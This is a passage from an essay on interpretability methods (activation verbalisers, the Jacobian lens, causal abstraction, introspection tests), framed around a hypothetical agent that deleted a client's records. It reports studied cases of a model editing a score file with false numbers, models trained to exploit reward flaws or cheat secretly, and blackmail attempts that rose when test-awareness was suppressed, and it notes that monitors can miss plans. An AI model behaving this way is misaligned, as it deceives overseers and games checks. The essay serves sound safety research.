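In another case, testers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes through the network supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

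Timing could matter in the same way in the storage case. If descriptions mentioned a missing backup before the agent issued the delete command, that would be evidence that the agent knew it was missing. If they mentioned it only while the agent was writing its report, the agent might have noticed too late.

Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about supposed flaws in the software that scores AI answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and had then taught it to exploit those flaws in secret. AI agents investigating the model could uncover this aim with a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

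However, the verbaliser was a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. When a description named the Oxford study, the name might have come from those weights rather than the activation. A verbaliser made from a different model would avoid this problem. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one model to describe the activations of several others, and in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) a small separate model outperformed verbalisers made from the larger models whose activations it read.

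Computation is another limit. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An agent's log can easily be longer than that, so investigators would have to choose which parts to examine.

### A lens for words the model might say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that requires less compute, called the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The method is based on which words a slight change to an activation would make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text.

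A Jacobian is a matrix of such sensitivities. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how small changes in that layer's activations affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. The lens then reads an activation h as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The product J_ℓ h estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer, and norm rescales it. The model uses the matrix W_U to turn final activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, leaving the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

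Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

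Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. This makes it less likely that the animal swap changed the answer directly, as it could have if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8".

The same method can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In a version of the blackmail scenario, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. This is much better evidence that the state affected behaviour than finding the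 words on a list. However, the related words included "experiment" and "simulation", so the researchers may have disturbed more than one belief.

### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a small number of these word directions can express. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers derived directions for intermediate concepts, such as the country in a question about its capital, without using the lens. Swapping only the J-space part of these directions changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

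The model can do many things without the J-space. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, the model got almost all problems wrong if they required several steps of reasoning that it didn't write out, but it could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

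Information can guide behaviour without appearing in the J-space. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it tracked the number of characters in each line, but the lens listed numbers only when someone asked about the length. So if the lens found nothing about backups in the storage agent, the agent could still have information about them. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety, that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training has made it routine.

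A list of words can also leave the model's intent ambiguous. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing it. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. The researchers take this as a sign of deceptive intent, but "manipulation" is also an ordinary term for processing data.

In another model, which researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "secretly" even on harmless requests. The lens already listed these words often after the model had read documents describing the cheats but before it had practised any, so they might reflect what it had read about as much as what it intended to do.

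The lens could also list "backup", "only" and "delete" without showing how they fit together, so it falls short of propositional interpretability. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to phrases, but a phrase alone doesn't specify a belief. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences, though these may be false. Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens and the autoencoders as complementary.

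### The comparison with consciousness

The title of the July paper refers to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can access. The J-space looks similar because it holds a limited amount of information, which the model can report and use in many tasks.

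Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space performs several functions of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. They take no position on phenomenal consciousness, or whether there is something it is like to be the system. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences.

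The summary claims that researchers can now meaningfully distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from its automatic ones. This claim bears on responsibility, but it seems premature. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict in general which tasks will use the J-space, and they suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it. On that definition, calling the storage agent's deletion "deliberate" would mean only that the deletion depended on the J-space, not that the agent had considered the consequences for the client.

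*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory's account of the brain, call the finding a landmark, but point out that the model lacks a body, lasting memories of events and the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. Four researchers on AI consciousness, including Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the internals of language models. But they remain very uncertain whether such models have experiences, and they question parts of the argument that the J-space is a global workspace.

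Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. For some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so there was weaker evidence that the model was reasoning in steps. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens gives some access to it, but takes no firm view on the comparison with the brain. Nanda expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false alarms, and would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses.

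Nanda's own team has moved towards methods it can test on practical safety problems, as Nanda explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers also have practical uses in mind for their two tools, although neither tool reveals much about the algorithms that produce a model's representations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use the autoencoder in future audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to flag transcripts for review, since it takes little enough compute to run at scale. A flag can be useful even if it is often wrong, because people can check it. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough, since a model might carry out a sophisticated plan that never appears there.

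## Interventions, and why many explanations can fit one network

The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a language model tested only one step in the model's reasoning. To explain a whole decision, researchers need an algorithm that specifies which facts the network works out, in what order, and how each one affects the next. Representationalists need one too, because they think a state's causal role makes it a belief, and an algorithm specifies those roles.

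Causal abstraction is a widely used way to make this precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations so that swapping matching states has the same effect in both. This test is much stricter than a probe, but many different algorithms can pass it for the same network.

### Swapping a state between two sums

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use the example of adding two-digit numbers. One plausible algorithm adds the ones digits and sets a "carry" variable to 1 if the result is more than 9, and to 0 otherwise. It then adds the tens digits and the carry. To test whether a language model works this way, researchers use two sums, a source and a base:

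1. They run the algorithm and the network on the source, 18 + 11. The ones digits add up to 9, so the carry is 0. They record this value, along with the network's activations at one layer.
2. They run both on the base, 27 + 64. The ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
3. They run the base again, but partway through they replace the algorithm's carry with the 0 from the source. In the network, they replace the part of the activations that supposedly encodes the carry with the same part from the source.
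4. They let both finish. The algorithm now answers 81, because it has lost the carried 1. If the network also answers 81, the swap counts as a match.

The test is informative because 81 is the wrong answer. A network that adds well would not normally give it, so something in the swapped part must be able to lower the result by ten.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps in which the two outputs agree. With n possible inputs, each serving both as base b and as source s,

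IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [A(b; v ← v(s)) = N(b; h ← h(s))]

Here A(b; v ← v(s)) is the algorithm's answer to b when its variable v is set to its value for s. N(b; h ← h(s)) is the network's answer to b when the matching part of its activations, h, is set to its value for s. The square bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. A score of 1 means every swap had the predicted effect, although researchers can test only a sample of swaps in large networks.

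A network rarely keeps a variable in a single unit, so researchers also need an alignment map, a function φ that translates its activations into new coordinates. They translate the base and source activations, swap the coordinates that stand for the carry, and translate the result back with the inverse of φ. The simplest maps leave the activations as they are. Linear maps rotate, stretch or mix them, and non-linear maps can change them in much more complicated ways.

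In the storage case, the variable would be whether another copy of the folder exists. Investigators could take its value from a run in which someone told the agent that there was no other copy, and insert that value into a rerun of the deletion. An agent that had deleted the folder out of ignorance should now keep it, while an indifferent one should still delete it.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

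Nobody can test every algorithm on every part of a large network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues therefore trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One algorithm could test whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then return 1 if both conditions hold. Another could test whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then return 1 if either condition holds. The two algorithms always give the same answers but compute different intermediate results, so one would expect the network to use one and not the other.

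Researchers who look for such algorithms usually start from either the network or a candidate algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its units as logical steps, for a total of 45,543 readings. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for places in the network where the algorithms' variables could be. They found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

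In another network with the same design, one unit can be read in two ways. Its activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one was 1, and lowest when both were 1. The unit computes "neither input is 1" if we set a high threshold for "yes", and "the inputs are not both 1" if we set a lower one. One circuit containing this unit had 24 readings. In half of them, the unit computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither". In the other half, the roles are reversed.

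Some of this abundance seems to come from interpreting every unit as a yes-or-no variable. Describing the unit as a rough count of how many inputs are 1 would cover both readings. When Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, only four fitted perfectly. All four start from whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, or from the opposites of these facts. The huge totals therefore exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Some disagreement remains, because the four formulas had 12 perfect placements between them, and a formula's different placements can't all be right if there is only one true account of where its variables are.

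Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These counts are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

Extra tasks had the opposite effect. When a network of fixed size had to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose to about four. Beyond that, more tasks made no statistically clear difference. This makes sense if a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for rival explanations.

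It is hard to say what this implies for language models, which are much larger than these networks but also do much more. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger networks, but think that anyone who expects this should show why. They also trained a somewhat larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its final layers, the only part small enough to search, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. So the problem isn't confined to toy logical functions, though this network is still much simpler than a language model.

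### Any algorithm, with a flexible enough map

The XOR experiment matched each variable to particular units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if there are no restrictions on the alignment map, apart from its being reversible and working one layer at a time. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

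- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as one could list all finite texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

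The match is perfect for every swap that uses states taken from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for modern networks. For example, they prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly lose no information about their input, if one ignores rounding.

The proof works because each layer still contains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use this information to calculate the values of the algorithm's variables and put each in its own coordinate. When a researcher swaps one of these coordinates, the inverse map selects activations that make the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm would have given. In effect, the map contains the algorithm, and the network contributes only a record of the input and a way of producing answers.

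The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it doesn't imply that a network that adds numbers also plays chess. Researchers turned to interventions because they couldn't tell such algorithms apart by behaviour alone, but with unrestricted maps they can't tell them apart by interventions either.

A theorem about which maps exist doesn't show that researchers will find a bad one in practice. So Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps for a task in which a language model continues a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm determines whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair, then gives the other name.

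The maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, at every size tested. These models could not do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Since the algorithm can't have been in the models, the maps must have learned to do the task themselves. Probes and other methods have also given misleading results on random networks, but the problem is more worrying here because interventions were supposed to show what a network actually uses.

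Other results were more reassuring. With linear maps, the score approached 100% only in the fully trained model, and rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. Even non-linear maps did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. On a different task, one of the algorithms never scored much above 50%, even with a non-linear map. The maps guaranteed by the theorem can therefore be hard to find, and those that researchers do find may not work on new inputs.

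### When gender seems to control a verb

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also create the appearance of a mechanism that isn't there, even though they seem like a sensible compromise because they can't carry out an algorithm of their own.

A competent language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because the subject is singular in both. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two numbers in some layer matter. One, g, records gender and is −1 for the man and 1 for the woman. The other, n, controls the verb, which is "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. Both sentences have n = −1, and the model never uses g to choose a verb.

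Now take the alignment map

z₁ = g, z₂ = n − g

To reverse it, set g = z₁ and n = z₁ + z₂. The sentence about the man has z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0, and the one about the woman has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −2. If we copy z₁ from the woman's sentence into the man's, we get z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. Then g = 1 and n = 1, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". Copying z₁ in the other direction gives n = −3, so the verb stays singular.

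The map has linked two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs by gender and another that steers the verb, so the model appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs. The paper calls the result a parasite feature. It proves that a reversible linear map can always produce one if a layer contains two different directions of this kind and the two groups of inputs are tightly clustered and far enough apart. The same holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

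The effect also appears in real models. The researchers trained maps that rotate the activations and then mix just two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make a subject's gender strongly influence whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so no one is likely to be fooled by it. The carry in two-digit addition is a more troubling case, because the hypothesis is so natural that it appeared in a benchmark for interpretability methods. Pure rotations could not find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps could, and swaps like the one that turned 91 into 81 mostly worked. Two checks suggest that this was a parasite feature too:

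- The researchers trained new maps in which the carry changed the answer by some other number, from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. All of these worked at least 96.6% of the time, although no sensible method of addition carries a 7.
- They removed the two directions that the map used. The model's accuracy at addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly seems to have needed them.

The second check is inconclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also represent the carry in a way these maps can't capture. But the successful swaps alone are poor evidence that it adds by carrying.

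Something similar could mislead an investigator in the storage case. The agent's activations might differ between folders with and without a backup just because the file lists look different, while an unrelated direction determined whether it deleted a folder. A map linking the two would make it seem that the agent took the missing backup into account, even if it never used that information.

### Does a rock run every program?

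Philosophers came across this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. An early answer was that the object's states must map to the program's states in a way that preserves the transitions between them. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition makes computation trivial.

A rock warming in the sun goes through a long series of slightly different physical states. If a program goes from state A to state B and back to A, we can label the rock's first state A, its second B and its third A. On the early answer, the rock has run the program. We could do the same for any program, so we would learn almost nothing about a brain from being told that it runs a particular one.

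Chalmers replied in the 1990s that this mapping ignores the rock's causal structure. The labels record what happened to the rock, but running a program also depends on what would have happened if the rock's state had been different. He also pointed out that a program's state usually has several parts. Each should correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts should affect one another as the program requires, an organisation that an ordinary rock lacks.

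Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to make this kind of reply precise. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network's variables into new ones without losing information, and then group them so that interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. They recognise that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a new and stronger triviality argument. It covers fewer programs than the argument about the rock, because the algorithm must solve the network's task. But the mappings it constructs get the causal structure right, including what would happen under interventions, so Chalmers's reply no longer seems enough.

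Geiger and colleagues illustrate how odd these mappings can be with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Each of two pairs of objects is either matched or mismatched, and the task is to say whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results. Another circuit might check the first pair and separately calculate the final answer from all four objects, without ever checking the second pair by itself.

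Yet this circuit computes enough to recover the missing check. The second pair must match if the first pair matches and the final answer is "alike", or if the first pair doesn't match and the final answer is "not alike". So there is a translation under which the circuit implements the obvious algorithm, although changing one of the translated variables means rewiring several parts of the circuit. Most people would say the circuit works differently. By contrast, a real network trained on this puzzle matched the obvious algorithm after a simple rotation of its activations, which seems much less contrived.

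Geiger and colleagues accept both mappings as implementations, because in principle each allows someone to control the system in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true statement about implementation is a good explanation. This avoids having to separate real implementations from fake ones. However, it means that a representationalist can't establish that a system has a certain belief just by showing that it implements an algorithm containing that belief, and also needs a reason to prefer that algorithm.

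The same choice affects whether we can say a system made a mistake. Suppose a network follows the obvious algorithm except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as matched. We could say it misrepresents this pair. But a second algorithm, with a special exception for this pair, would describe the network perfectly, with no misrepresentation. To attribute an error to the network, we have to prefer the first algorithm despite its slightly worse fit, perhaps because it is simpler or because the rest of the system treats the exception as a fault.

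If the storage agent was ignorant, its mistake may have been of this kind. An investigator could say that the agent falsely represented a similarly named folder as a backup, or that it correctly represented that a folder with a similar name existed and was disposed to delete anything that had such a double. Only the first description attributes a belief about backups to the agent.

### Ways to narrow the choice

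One response is to keep restricting the maps. A reason to favour linear maps is that later layers of a network can easily use information that is laid out linearly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had shown that a causal variable had a non-linear representation. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do store them non-linearly, so a linear map can miss information that is present. The parasite features show that a linear map can also find things that aren't there. And a researcher who allows only linear maps has assumed part of the answer to how the network encodes information.

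Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. If we think a child who solves the puzzle about pairs with shapes and faces is following the obvious algorithm, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too. Likewise, an explanation of a network should predict how the network will handle inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables identified with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. This requirement would rule out the non-linear maps that failed on new names.

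Testing a map on new examples wouldn't rule out all parasite features, though. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* trained a map that made a review's subject determine whether Llama called the review positive or negative. The map was trained on words such as "movie" and "meal" and tested on words such as "concert" and "breakfast", along with new adjectives. It still worked, making the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map links two directions that are real features of the model, so they are also present for new words. A map that passes tests on new examples has therefore found something stable in the network, but the network may not use it in the way the algorithm says.

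Simplicity, a natural tie-breaker, didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that it should. If two explanations describe quite different mechanisms, it would be strange to reject one only because it needs one more unit.

They see more promise in requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. They suggest, for example, that it should also show that the parts of the network it leaves out make no difference. The addition example supports this approach, because the carry looked convincing when judged by swaps alone, and the other checks exposed the problem. Trying to make the same kind of map support an absurd hypothesis seems an especially good check, since it is easy to do and shows directly how little a successful swap proves. Using several tests does not guarantee that only one explanation will remain, but it can rule out many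 bad ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's behavior on a given range of inputs has a single ideal explanation, not many equally good ones. This explanation consists of the computations the network performs on the representations it has learned. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and not only its outputs. This would exclude an algorithm that gets the right answers through unrelated steps. But activations are lists of numbers, while the steps of an algorithm are things like "carry the 1". Comparing them requires an alignment map, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

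We can also accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation either. For example, an engineer who wants to stop the storage agent from deleting files without a backup can use any intervention that reliably does so.

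An investigator who wants to know why the agent deleted the client's records needs to know whether the agent registered that there was no other copy, but not where in the network it did so. Swaps may not settle this if the investigator measures only their effect on whether the agent deletes the folder, because a fact that the agent registered and ignored would have no effect on the deletion. The investigator would need a task in which that fact affects what the agent does, such as answering whether the folder has a backup.

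## What a system says about its own states

The simplest task of this kind is answering a question. If the company asked the storage agent whether the client's folder had a backup, the agent could answer correctly without knowing anything about itself, because the question is about files. Asking whether the agent knew about the backup status when it deleted the folder, or why it went ahead, calls for a self-report, a statement about the agent's own states. People routinely rely on self-reports to learn what others know and want. A language model produces them just as readily, but it could do so even without access to its own states.

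### Learned ways of talking about minds

Models learn from text in which people describe what they think, feel and intend. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of predicting how an online comment continues after the words "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". A model can do this well if it knows what people tend to write about seeing. Its own activations would hardly help, because someone else wrote the comment. Such training puts little pressure on a model to develop introspection, the ability to detect and describe its own states, or to treat the word "I" as referring to itself.

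Later training rewards helpful answers and correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. The essay accepts that a model might do better in this training if it noticed unusual combinations of concepts in its own processing. But representing this as a fact about itself would take several more steps.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that one model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing isn't a valid example of introspection. Writers have described drafting and revising in many interviews, so a model can give a plausible account of writing a poem whether or not it did anything similar.

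Developers also shape how models talk about themselves. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. Changing the models' activations reversed this effect. A model's denial that it has feelings may therefore reflect little more than its fine-tuning, and a claim to have feelings is no better as evidence.

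Models even get simple facts about themselves wrong. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) asked recent models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them. They correctly named their family, such as Claude, but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own score on an index of AI capabilities. Models barely changed their estimates when they could test themselves. Variengien suggests that models' picture of themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. If so, a storage agent that claims it always checks for backups may be describing how people expect an assistant to behave.

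### Criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a report must meet to demonstrate introspection. Suppose the storage agent reports that it knew there was no backup.

- Accuracy: the agent must have been in the state it describes.
- Grounding: the report must causally depend on that state, so that the agent would have answered differently if it hadn't known. A model that has learned to describe itself as a transformer is accurate, but it would give this description without examining anything inside itself.
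- Internality: the influence must not run through text the agent has already produced. If the agent wrote "no backup found" and later read that line, it learned about itself in the way any other reader could.
- Metacognitive representation: the agent must have registered that it was in this state, and not merely put the state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and end with "love" only because that word has become likely.

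Other researchers put more weight on whether the system knows something about itself that an outsider couldn't easily find out. Their example is temperature, a setting T that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. If the network gives token i a score of zᵢ, the software picks it with probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A language model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token when its sampling temperature is low, and its text becomes erratic when the temperature is high. A model that has just written something erratic can therefore infer that its temperature is high. This counts as introspection under a weak definition, which requires only an accurate report of a state that is partly caused by that state. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any process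 an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models could appear to introspect about temperature under the weak definition but failed to meet the stricter one.

The stricter definition suits an investigation because an agent's answer adds no information if anyone could work it out by reading the agent's log.

### Injecting a concept

Ordinary conversation can't show whether a report is grounded, because the questioner doesn't know what state the model is in. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a way round this that Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares to neurosurgery. The experimenter puts a known state into the model and then asks about it. For the word "bread", the procedure is as follows:

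1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for "bread". The result is a vector v that stands for the concept.
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers may inject thoughts into the model's activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
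3. From just before the question until the end of the answer, replace the activations h at that layer with h + s·v, where s is the strength of the injection.
4. Count a success only if the answer makes sense, reports an injected thought and names the right concept, and if the model reports the thought before writing the concept's name.
5. Run trials without an injection and count how often the model reports one anyway.

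The timing of the report matters for internality because once the model has written "bread" for no apparent reason, it could infer from its own text that something is wrong. Answering "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought is also some indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, since a tendency to write "bread" wouldn't by itself make the model write "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment doesn't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation.

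Lindsey tested nine released Claude models. The best, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the most effective injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Base models did much worse, with false alarms at least as common as successes. This suggests that later training matters, although nobody designed it to teach introspection.

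In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the response denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Even the successes contained claims that the experimenters couldn't check. VentureBeat reported that a Claude model injected with "betrayal" described something that felt like an intrusive thought. The experimenters knew what they had injected, but not whether anything felt intrusive.

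With these success rates, a correct report means far more than the lack of one. Suppose there is an even chance that an experimenter has injected a concept, and that the model reports it correctly 20% of the time. If the model doesn't report it, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%

Opus 4.1 did even worse when the experimenters asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections. Only two of 50 responses suggested introspection. If the storage agent were no better at this, its failure to mention knowing about the missing backup would be very weak evidence that it had not known.

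Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the storage case because it concerns what a model meant to do. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense, as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask an agent about its intentions. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either case, so its claim to have intended it was false.

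### A year of replications

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the main experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a replication by Vogel on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small model. The dispute is now mostly about whether these results require introspection.

One rival explanation is that injections shift a model's preference between "yes" and "no", whatever the question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But a count of answers can miss a real change in the preference, which is better measured by the log-odds, log(p(yes)/p(no)). Suppose an injection always raises the log-odds by 4. If a model is almost certain that the Earth isn't flat, with log-odds of −10, the probability of "yes"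 rises only from 0.005% to 0.25%. If the log-odds for the question about injected thoughts start at −4, the probability rises from 1.8% to 50%. The lack of false alarms when there is no injection doesn't rule out this explanation, since nothing raises the log-odds in those trials.

Across 14 open models, injections raised the log-odds of "yes" about as much, on average, for the question about injected thoughts as for unrelated factual questions, though individual models differed widely in both directions. A general shift towards "yes" can explain why a model reports an injection, but not why it names the right concept. The injected vector could explain the correct naming directly, by making words related to the concept more likely while the model answers. Some experimenters therefore stop the injection before the answer begins. Under this condition, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept some ability to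 identify the concept.

A different explanation is that models detect that something is odd without recognising that it is inside them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell whether their activations or their input had been manipulated. They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the test doesn't show that the models have special access to their own states.

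According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald found that open models could detect that a concept had been injected but often made up which one. They also investigated whether an injection makes the model process an ordinary prompt as unusual. With "bread" active, a prompt unrelated to bread might register as unusual, and the model might report an injection for that reason. A counterargument is that a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so a model that gets from one to the other must be doing more than repeating what the experimenters put in.

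Low success rates may also understate what models can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the directions associated with refusing requests from a model's activations raised correct detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A greater willingness to say "yes" to everything would have produced many more false alarms, so some of the original failures probably came from a trained reluctance to report inner states. However, this doesn't rule out that injections themselves push the model towards "yes".

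In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models, tested several explanations that don't involve introspection, and examined how models' trained denials that they have mental states affect their accuracy. The results were messy, and Shiller concludes that other factors account for much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it. These results don't settle the matter, because the strongest models are the most plausible candidates for introspection, and only the companies that own them can inject a concept into their activations and check whether their answers depend on it. Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

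Even if a model could clearly detect injected concepts, that would not show that the agent in the storage case could report its own states. An injected concept is out of place, so a model could detect it through a general mechanism for noticing unusual activity. That mechanism would have nothing to detect if the agent had registered the missing backup while reading a list of files. A model that can report one kind of state also might not be able to report others. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that training could produce separate mechanisms for different internal states, just as an animal that can tell day from night need not see colours.

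### Written reasoning as a report

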